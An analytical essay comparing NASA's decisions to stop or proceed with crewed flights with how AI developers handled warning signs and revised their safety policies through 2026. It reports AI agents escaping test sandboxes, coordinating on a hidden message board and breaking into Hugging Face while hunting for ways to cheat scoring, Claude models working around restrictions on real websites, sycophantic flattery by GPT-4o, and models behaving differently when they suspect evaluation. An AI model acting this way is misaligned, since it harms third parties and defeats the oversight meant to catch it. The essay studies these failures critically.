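After Columbia, NASA gave its engineering and safety staff more independence from the managers who ran each programme. This arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006, when Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off small ramps on its tank. NASA rated the hazard in its worst risk category. Both men wrote their objections on the document that certified the shuttle for flight.

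NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. He argued that waiting for new ramps would crowd the remaining flights together before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, which would create pressure of its own. If foam damaged Discovery, the crew could shelter in the space station until a rescue shuttle arrived. Griffin accepted a risk of losing the vehicle but thought the risk to the crew was small. O'Connor and Scolese still opposed the launch but did not appeal the decision, because the crew would have somewhere to shelter.

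The rescue plan had a weakness, since the second shuttle would have used a tank with the same kind of ramps. But Griffin stated the hazard, the consequences of waiting and his reasons for launching, and people who disagreed could challenge each of them. He therefore accepted the risk deliberately, rather than letting a standard slip unnoticed. Discovery returned safely, but that does little to show whether Griffin or his critics had judged the risk correctly.

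### Starliner's return without its crew

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time in June 2024, taking Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station. Several thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time the crew could not fully control its position and direction. They recovered control and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the two should return in Starliner or wait for a Dragon capsule built by Boeing's competitor, SpaceX.

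NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman (2026), told staff in *Message from Jared Isaacman* that ten thrusters had been declared failed on an uncrewed flight in 2019 and three on another in 2022. Investigators had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as unexplained, and NASA launched the crew without fully understanding the risk. NASA had also gone through more than 30 scheduled launch attempts, which Isaacman thought had produced pressure and "decision fatigue". The decision to launch fits Vaughan's cycle well, but the decision about the return turned out differently.

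During the summer, Boeing's engineers argued that they knew enough to be confident the thrusters would work on the way home. NASA's managers and engineers could not agree that this was enough, according to NASA Watch (2024). Steve Stich, who managed the programme for NASA, said that they could not "totally prove with certainty" that tests on the ground had reproduced the problem in orbit, The Space Review reported. In late August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. It took inconclusive data as a reason to keep the crew off, though it had taken such data as a reason to fly before Challenger's launch.

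NASA took months to settle the burden of proof for Starliner's safety. Charles Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, said that many people thought their task was to prove Starliner safe for the crew. Gizmodo reports that he thought NASA should have ruled out a return in Starliner from the start unless engineers could show that the failures would not recur. Both approaches require proof of safety, but under the first, people keep working towards a return in Starliner by default, while under the second, they prepare the alternative and have no plan to defend.

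Accounts of the argument also differ. NASA officials said at the time that the final decision was unanimous, and Stich admitted only to "some tension in the room". Isaacman later wrote that the disagreement had turned into unprofessional conduct, with some people pressing for options that would keep the Starliner programme alive. Isaacman, who took office in December 2025, was criticizing his predecessors' decisions and had flown twice on Dragon. However, an independent team had completed the report he was summarizing before he took office, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

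Starliner landed safely in September 2024, but a thruster failure left part of its control system without a backup during re-entry. The lost backup suggests that NASA had not been too cautious, even though the landing was safe. NASA could not have known about the failure when it made its decision.

The pressure affected how NASA described the flight afterwards. NASA did not declare a mishap, even though the cost was about $200 million and its threshold for the most serious category was $2 million. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced this decision. Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that the safety panel had at first praised NASA's handling of the mission. NASA put the flight in the most serious category in February 2026, after classifying the near miss as something milder for well over a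 year.

NASA now says it will not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers have found and corrected the causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. In June 2026, the next flight, without a crew, still had no date and was possibly up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now (2026).

### Artemis II and the heat shield

On the day NASA released the Starliner report, it was rehearsing the launch of Artemis II, which was to take four astronauts around the Moon. When the uncrewed Orion capsule returned from the previous mission, Artemis I, in 2022, its heat shield had lost pieces of charred material in more than 100 places, which engineers had not predicted.

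After investigating for about two years, NASA announced in December 2024 that gas had built up inside the heat shield material and cracked it because the gas could not escape fast enough. The Artemis II capsule already had a similar shield. Replacing it would have meant a long delay, so NASA kept it and changed the re-entry path to reduce the conditions that had caused the cracking. Managers pointed out that the temperature inside the Artemis I capsule had stayed safe, and an independent review team accepted NASA's explanation of the cracking.

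Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, was not convinced. He argued that NASA could not reliably predict how cracks would form and grow, and that it was reasoning as it had before the Columbia accident. The comparison is fair in one respect, since NASA was again preparing to fly with damage that the heat shield's design had not allowed for. But before both shuttle accidents, engineers had never found out why the damage occurred. This time NASA had reproduced it in the laboratory and changed the flight in response. The dispute is mainly about whether small laboratory samples can show how a full-sized shield will behave.

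NASA had therefore accepted that it had to explain the damage. Once it was satisfied with its explanation, critics had to show that the explanation was wrong, which is difficult without a test flight, and a single safe return could not settle the question either.

### What went with stopping

| Decision | Who had to prove what | Formal objections | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked liners, 2002 | Engineers had to justify flying again | None needed | Repairs lasting about four months | Stopped |
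| Discovery, 2006 | The administrator could proceed without satisfying those who objected | Recorded by the heads of safety and engineering | Wait for new ramps | Launched |
| Starliner's return, 2024 | Unclear at first, then supporters had to show that the thrusters would work | Open disagreement, then a unanimous decision | Return on Dragon | Kept the crew off |
| Artemis II | NASA had to explain the damage, then critics had to refute the explanation | Outside critics, with an independent review in support of NASA | Replace the shield after a long delay | Went ahead |

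Neither independent technical authority nor recorded dissent distinguishes the two decisions to stop from the two decisions to go ahead. NASA stopped in 2002 before it had strengthened the role of its independent engineers, and launched in 2006 over their written objections. Recording an objection does not guarantee a halt, but it may still be worthwhile because it forces the person in charge to give reasons and take responsibility.

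Having an alternative available seems to matter more. Dragon made it much easier to keep the crew off Starliner, which lowered the threshold for stopping. The shelter on the space station in 2006 had the opposite effect because it reduced the harm a damaged shuttle would do, which made launching easier to justify. A backup can therefore encourage an organization to stop if it replaces the risky system, or to go on if it only limits the damage when that system fails.

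Backups can also create pressure to go ahead. NASA had paid for two capsules so that it would not depend on either one. Its wish to keep both at times overrode technical concerns about Starliner, according to Aerospace America's account of the investigation. The two-capsule policy gave NASA a way to stop in August 2024, but it had also helped push NASA to launch in June.

These four cases are weak evidence about causes. All come from one agency, and they are well known partly because people argued about them or because an accident followed. If an arrangement were present in two of the four cases by chance, it would match the two stops one time in six, so anyone who tried several arrangements would have a good chance of finding a match. The definitions are also flexible, since the alternative fits the pattern only if a four-month repair in 2002 counts as available and a wait for new ramps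 in 2006 does not.

NASA's own files could provide better evidence. NASA holds a readiness review before every crewed launch, so researchers could list every review in which somebody objected, including the many now forgotten, and compare what happened before and after NASA gave its engineers more independence. They would also need to check whether the new safeguards changed behaviour elsewhere. Sedlar and colleagues found several writers who warned that people may treat a new protective measure as the solution to a problem and then take more liberties because of it.

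## How AI developers have responded to warning signs

AI developers have had no equivalent of the Rogers Commission, and the nearest thing to an accident inquiry is a developer's published report on its own incident. The most detailed one covers a break-in in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June, and the company restarted its tests four days before the break-in.

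### The Hugging Face break-in

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They worked as agents, running programs and carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it away from the internet and other agents. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

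The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026 gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file | No recorded response |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Training continued |
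| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the server, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
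| 7 July | The rebuilt server was running | Restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and began a new message board | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unidentified AI system | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

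OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July. Two outside groups, the AI testing organization METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, then studied the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the second message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored so they could cheat. Many had impossible tasks.

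An early article in The Decoder, *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, reported that at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery of its own role. According to dates OpenAI gave later, the gap was about eight weeks.

Avoiding outcome bias means judging the decision of 27 June on what the responders knew at the time. They had found that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. This was a warning sign in Vaughan's sense, because the sandbox was not working as its designers had predicted. But agents in a hacking test are expected to behave somewhat like hackers, and the responders may have thought the activity was part of the exercise. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons.

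### What leaders knew and what OpenAI stopped

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it changed this to "should have", which concedes a failure and not just a missed opportunity. OpenAI also acknowledged weaknesses in how staff had responded to early warnings and passed them on.

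According to both documents, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But one team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had identified it on 27 June, eight days before the leaders dealt with the outage. The July repairs closed the routes the agents had used and incidentally wiped the board, but did nothing to change the agents' behaviour. The agents found new routes within about a day of the restart.

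Months earlier, two employees had emailed senior OpenAI executives a different warning. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to a New York Times article republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. A Chinese account of the same article, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the company took every safety concern seriously but recognized that it had to improve faster.

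The emails are the clearest evidence of production pressure in the case. The employees had also identified a gap that turned out to matter. OpenAI used software to check the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misconduct, but not in these tests. It later estimated that the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors in its investigation.

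Developers can monitor a test without stopping it, so a tight release schedule is a weak reason to refuse monitoring, although monitoring thousands of agents does take staff and computing power. The Times described the emails without publishing them in full, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the employees asked for or what resources that would have required.

After the discovery, OpenAI stopped the test, and by 25 July it had also halted all use and training of the research model that had driven the attack and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that on 28 July the chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke publicly about a pause. OpenAI's largest planned training run was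 still on hold on 26 August, and the company described the cost and delay as significant.

Those delays allow a rough estimate of how little evidence would have justified a halt in June. The estimate assumes that ending the run on 27 June and investigating would have taken two days. Some of OpenAI's most important training was on hold for at least 29 days. Even if losing a day of the test set OpenAI back as much as losing a day of that training, the halt would have been worthwhile if it had more than about a 1 in 15 chance of preventing the later pause. If losing a day of the test set OpenAI back a tenth as much, a chance of about 1 in 145 would have been enough. Neither figure includes the harm to Hugging Face.

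OpenAI has since changed who has the burden of proof. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity on 27 June was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause if the alert had been rated severe enough. The rule could weaken if false alarms are common and pauses expensive, because staff would be tempted to rate alerts as less severe or to declare them false on thinner evidence. OpenAI could check for this by recording how often responders dismiss alerts and having someone else review a sample of the dismissals.

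### What a company's own report can show

A developer's report is good evidence about events that computers recorded. OpenAI could date many of the agents' actions to the minute, and Hugging Face had independently found some of the same stolen credentials and the same outside account. Statements that embarrass the developer are also fairly believable. OpenAI volunteered the late-May observation and the advice of 27 June, both of which made its conduct look worse.

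The claim that leaders did not know about the message board is weaker evidence, since it helps excuse them. OpenAI also had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* mentions a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and a demand from 15 states that OpenAI preserve its documents.

The technical report's largest omission is the reasoning of the people involved. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it contained essentially none of OpenAI employees' thinking. The Rogers Commission could ask Mulloy why he had waived a launch constraint and compare his answer with those of others who were present. Nobody has publicly questioned the staff who advised on 27 June that the run could continue, or whoever approved the restart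 on 7 July.

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days without pay. They studied over a thousand transcripts of the agents' work, mostly from the week of the attack. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident. METR has since called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, with access to training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

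Published reports also cannot show how often warning signs occur. In *Deviant Machines*, a study of 18 AI incidents, the Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) point out that a developer controls the records, the labels and the timing of disclosure. In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's reported cases, monitors covered only 20% of samples. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would probably miss a behaviour that occurred once, but would have about a 90% chance of catching one that occurred ten times. A company that monitors more closely will find more warning signs, so counts of disclosed incidents are a poor way to compare developers.

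### Normalization, structural secrecy or inexperience

The first evidence for normalization is that cheating had become familiar. In the technical report, OpenAI called it a common problem in training and testing, and said it had corrected the vast majority of the cheats it had observed. When OpenAI reviewed old records after the break-in, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased during one of the training runs for the research model, and that some of those attempts had earned the model a reward. Staff who regularly saw cheating could have viewed the message board as one more example, much as NASA's managers viewed each new foam strike as "in-family".

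The decision of 27 June also resembles one round of Vaughan's cycle, because responders saw a possible danger, investigated it and let the work go on. But there is no sign that their decision became a precedent. On 5 July staff treated the damage to the server as a security incident and took the server offline the same day, which suggests they did not regard the damage as normal.

Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that normalization "remains a hypothesis", because one episode per organization cannot show repeated acceptance and the record of decisions is too short to test it. Their conclusion holds even if one counts decisions instead of episodes. The OpenAI episode included at least three occasions when somebody might have intervened (late May, 27 June and early July), but different people seem to have been responsible each time, and nothing published shows that any of them relied on an earlier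 acceptance.

Some employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). These complaints could be evidence of normalization of deviance if the company had grown used to poor security, but it may instead never have given security much priority. The complaints also concerned security in general, not agents escaping from tests.

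Structural secrecy is the best-supported explanation for the restart on 7 July. People in two parts of the company had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the outage apparently did not know it existed. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. One team did know, but the information had not reached the people who needed it, as with Transocean's warning from the North Sea. But structural secrecy does not explain the advice of 27 June, because the responders who gave it had traced the activity to the message board themselves. Nor does it explain the executives' reply to the two employees, who had told them directly about the lack of monitoring.

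Inexperience may explain more of what happened on 27 June. OpenAI called the break-in "unprecedented", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and described it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. Its response procedures distinguished security incidents from safety incidents, and the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI is now writing rules about which behaviours staff must report and who can stop a test, which suggests the old rules were unclear. The crew at Macondo had a similar difficulty with their pressure test.

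But inexperience is a weaker excuse for the response in May. The team saw internet access that was already forbidden, and they could have recognized a breach of the sandbox without foreseeing a mass attack. By 5 July, agents had also taken control of a server, so the people who approved the restart had evidence of a serious failure even without knowing about the message board.

The three explanations can overlap. Inexperience could have led the team in May to underrate what it saw and tell too few people, and production pressure could then have encouraged a quick restart. OpenAI's internal messages from 27 June and 5–7 July would help distinguish between them. The case for normalization would be much stronger if responders had dismissed many similar alerts before and gave those dismissals as their reason for continuing. If the alert was the first of its kind, inexperience would be more likely.

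### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described the choice it faced in an earlier case. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

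In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company chose to release the update rather than hold it back because of these impressions alone. It later called this "the wrong call".

The favourable test results were weak evidence against the testers' concern, because none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Like Boisjoly, the testers could not quantify their concern. Their impressions were probably too vague to justify abandoning the update, but they could have justified spending a few days finding out what was wrong. The testers had mostly commented on tone and style, though, so OpenAI might not have known what to look for.

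The release was also easier to defend than a shuttle launch because OpenAI could reverse it, and fully withdrawing it took only about a day. Reversibility limits the possible loss, so it takes stronger evidence to justify stopping a release, but a reversal does not undo the harm to someone who has already acted on bad advice.

Afterwards OpenAI undertook to block a release over qualitative concerns, even when its measurements looked good. This is close to Vaughan's view that engineers' hunches should be enough to delay a launch. If the Times account is right, within about a year executives were citing the release schedule as a reason to continue tests despite two employees' concerns. The 2025 promise was about releasing models, while the employees were worried about monitoring them during tests, so this was not clearly a relapse. The two cases also involved different hazards, so they do not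 show that accepting one led to accepting the other.

### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic came to see one warning sign as more worrying than it first had. In July 2026 it reported that its Claude models had reached real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, it at first mainly blamed the setup of the exercises, partly because the models had stated in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased. It had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

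Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, in tests and in the company's everyday work. Usually it had met a restriction and found a way around it. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

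The company therefore took broad action on evidence of very little harm, without demanding proof of danger. The suspension probably cost much less than OpenAI's pause in training, though, since many tests can run without the live internet. It shows that Anthropic would accept some inconvenience as a precaution, but not how much evidence it would want before halting the training or sale of a major model.

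The October report also revealed a slow response to a false tip about unsolved murders, which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent to a Philadelphia police website in July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The criticism is reasonable even though the tip did no known harm, because Anthropic had already told the public on 30 July that Claude could reach real systems during tests. Anthropic's readiness to suspend internet access made no difference while nobody at the company had noticed the tip. The police were unlikely to raise the alarm either, because the tip had ended up marked as spam.

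## Changes in AI developers' safety policies and release decisions

Written safety policies are more useful than a single incident for detecting a slipping standard. An incident shows how a developer behaved over a few weeks, which is too short a time to reveal one. Companies publish their policies in dated versions, so readers can compare the wording and check what happened before each change. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these revisions to distinguish drifting standards from learning.

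### The argument that AI companies are drifting

Barkett and colleagues studied the Challenger launch, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes. They argue that AI companies now show the four conditions that came before those disasters:

- Production pressure. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle.
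- False assurance from past success. Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next model will be safe too.
- Structural secrecy. Safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information, so concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- Weak outside oversight. Companies write their own safety rules and judge whether they have followed them.

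The last condition is the easiest to confirm from public documents. The evidence for the first is thinner. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA, but they support this with four works on AI competition, three of them from 2014 to 2018. Those three predate the safety policies, so they cannot be evidence that anyone has since weakened them.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun", because the full record of a drift is available only after a disaster. Policy revisions and researchers' resignations fit their theory, but would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues chose the three accidents they studied for the quality of the records, so the cases cannot show how often the four conditions end in failure.

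One proposed test of whether companies are learning or drifting is to examine the timing and direction of their policy changes. If they are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and make the danger thresholds stronger or more precise. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, make the wording more permissive, and further entrench provisions about rivals. The test was left for future work.

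### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and what it must do if it finds them. The April 2025 revision allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

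A rival's release can justify relaxing a safeguard, because holding back a model prevents less harm when people can already get something equally dangerous. But if every developer adopted a clause allowing this, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

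OpenAI also stopped covering persuasion under the framework, saying it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both changes. Other changes were stricter, including a new requirement for written reports on how well safeguards work. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was improving its models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. The release schedule was therefore one stated reason for changing how OpenAI tests for danger, though automated tests may be perfectly good. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

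### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this commitment, but the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced it with something much narrower.

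| Question | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When must Anthropic hold back? | When it cannot meet the required safeguards | When it has a clear lead, or when all relevant rivals have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched |
| What if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous? | Treat the model as dangerous | Publish the evidence and explain why the benefits justify the risk |
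| What if rivals are less careful? | A footnote allows lower safeguards | Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone |
| Who checks? | A yearly outside review of whether staff followed the procedures | The same, plus a published outside review of the risk assessment in some cases |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its safety policy. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could put the highest safeguards in place alone. It also argued that if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace of development, but conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

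The first reason came from what Anthropic had learned in testing, while the other two concern politics and competition. Anthropic announced and explained the change, so this was not a gradual, unacknowledged rise in the standard of evidence. But uncertainty about a model no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically. Under the new policy, the company has to explain itself but does not have to stop.

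Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who argued for the rewrite, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His description matches the warning that fixed thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates of danger. Mowshowitz's main complaint, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that Anthropic went back on commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

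Anthropic replaced some of its firm commitments with public goals, but the goals still had substance. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met one of them, an automated method of finding ways around its biological weapons filters, nearly three months early.

In a smaller revision in October 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six and disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It explained that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. That is plausible, but the company still responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

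On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protecting models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that such thefts would add little to the particular dangers the standard addressed. But the company first had to meet the standard later that month, so the timing invites suspicion, as it did when NASA revised its rule for cracked turbine blades.

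The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so that a model that makes research dramatically faster no longer crosses it if other factors slow progress by as much. Anthropic said it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, which it had found hard to define. The new version also guarantees an unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff. Anthropic cited sensitive information and the company's growth. This change may be sensible for security, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake.

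### Disputes over what the rules require

A developer can also relax a rule by reinterpreting it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group for which Gallagher wrote, accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the rating required misalignment safeguards, which protect against harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

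OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it had no robust way to measure. The framework partly supports this reading, because its description of the danger combines hacking ability with autonomy. But the safeguards listed beside that description apply to large-scale use within OpenAI as soon as a model is rated High, with no condition about autonomy.

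Even on OpenAI's reading, the company could not show that the model lacked the autonomy in question, and it treated this uncertainty as a reason to proceed. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 would have required the stronger safeguards under the same uncertainty. The framework had also warned in 2025 that such models might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services", so inexperience is a weaker excuse for what happened in July 2026.

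Gallagher describes a simpler case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the rule did not apply to coding models. A week is too short for gradual drift, so xAI may never have treated the rule as binding. Gallagher's organization made these accusations itself, and she only summarizes the companies' replies, but the test score and limit are specific enough to check.

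### Decisions to hold back

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards included filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and better protection against theft of the model. This is a clear case of an AI developer keeping the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, because Anthropic did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous.

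The precaution was also fairly inexpensive. Anthropic still released the model and later described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. It withdrew its broader commitment before reaching levels at which compliance might have required a long pause. This fits the simple stopping model, in which a precaution needs less evidence than a halt, but it does not show that Anthropic would have stopped if no affordable safeguard had been available.

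In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that autumn, and Axios reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. These statements are good evidence that people at the companies take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that any company would stop alone, since each company loses less by stopping when a rule binds them all.

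Amodei still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), but Anthropic on its own delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei described the delay as proactive and not prompted by an incident (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). It could last longer if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

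Anthropic therefore accepted a delay without proof of danger, eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much. Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

### Applying the test

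| Change | Direction | Main reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer testing interval, October 2024 | Looser | Rushed tests were poor |
| OpenAI's rivals clause, April 2025 | Looser, with conditions | Other developers might release dangerous models |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard, May 2025 | Looser | Insider theft would add little risk |
| Opus 4 safeguards, May 2025 | Stricter | Tests could not rule out danger |
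| Anthropic's rewrite, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Ambiguous tests, politics and rivals |
| Anthropic's research threshold, July 2026 | Looser | The old definition did not capture the intended danger |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Stricter | Security and alignment needed more time |

The results are mixed. Most changes to written rules loosened them, as the drift theory predicts, and Anthropic went from mentioning rivals in a footnote to making them a central reason for its policy. But several of the looser rules followed experience with testing, and both decisions about particular models were cautious. Later revisions also strengthened parts of Anthropic's policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, the power to request external reviews.

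A fuller test would need better evidence than the reasons companies publish. Timing alone may not help much, because if important releases by rivals came at random about once a month, 63% of policy revisions would follow one within a month by chance, and 86% within two months. Researchers could list the competitive events and safety findings in advance, then ask people who do not know the dates to judge whether each revision made the policy stricter. With only two companies and a handful of major revisions, the answer would still be uncertain.

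### When a model suspects a test

A safety standard can weaken even if nobody changes its wording. Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, assuming it will behave similarly in use. That assumption may fail if the model suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

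Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 10% of test scenarios when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. A safe model never misbehaves. If neither model ever suspected a test, 29 clean results in a row would favour the safe explanation by about 20 to 1. If both suspected a test 96% of the time, equally strong evidence would require about 750 clean results in a row, and 100 would favour the safe explanation by only about 1.5 to 1.

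This example assumes the worst about how suspicion affects behaviour. A model may suspect it is being tested and still act as it would anywhere else. If it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, its good behaviour in tests may carry over. Test results are weaker evidence when a model is more suspicious in tests than in use and behaves better because of it. Developers can check for this by making tests more realistic, comparing scenarios with and without signs of suspicion, and monitoring what models do in real work.

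Both companies' policies recognize that models may distort their test results. OpenAI's framework tells staff to assume a cautiously high level of ability if a model deliberately underperforms. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep ruling out sabotage, because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. But a developer that keeps the same pass mark while its models become more suspicious of being tested is accepting weaker evidence of safety, and comparing policy documents would not reveal this change.

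### Catching a model trying to escape

An alarming safety test result may also fail to change a decision. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted that even catching a model trying to escape would persuade a developer to withdraw it. He thought colleagues could explain away a single incident, and the company would have strong commercial reasons to carry on while its rivals did.

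In 2026 the response was stronger than he had feared, but it came only after serious harm. OpenAI let its test continue after the warning in June. It halted the research model and some important training only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

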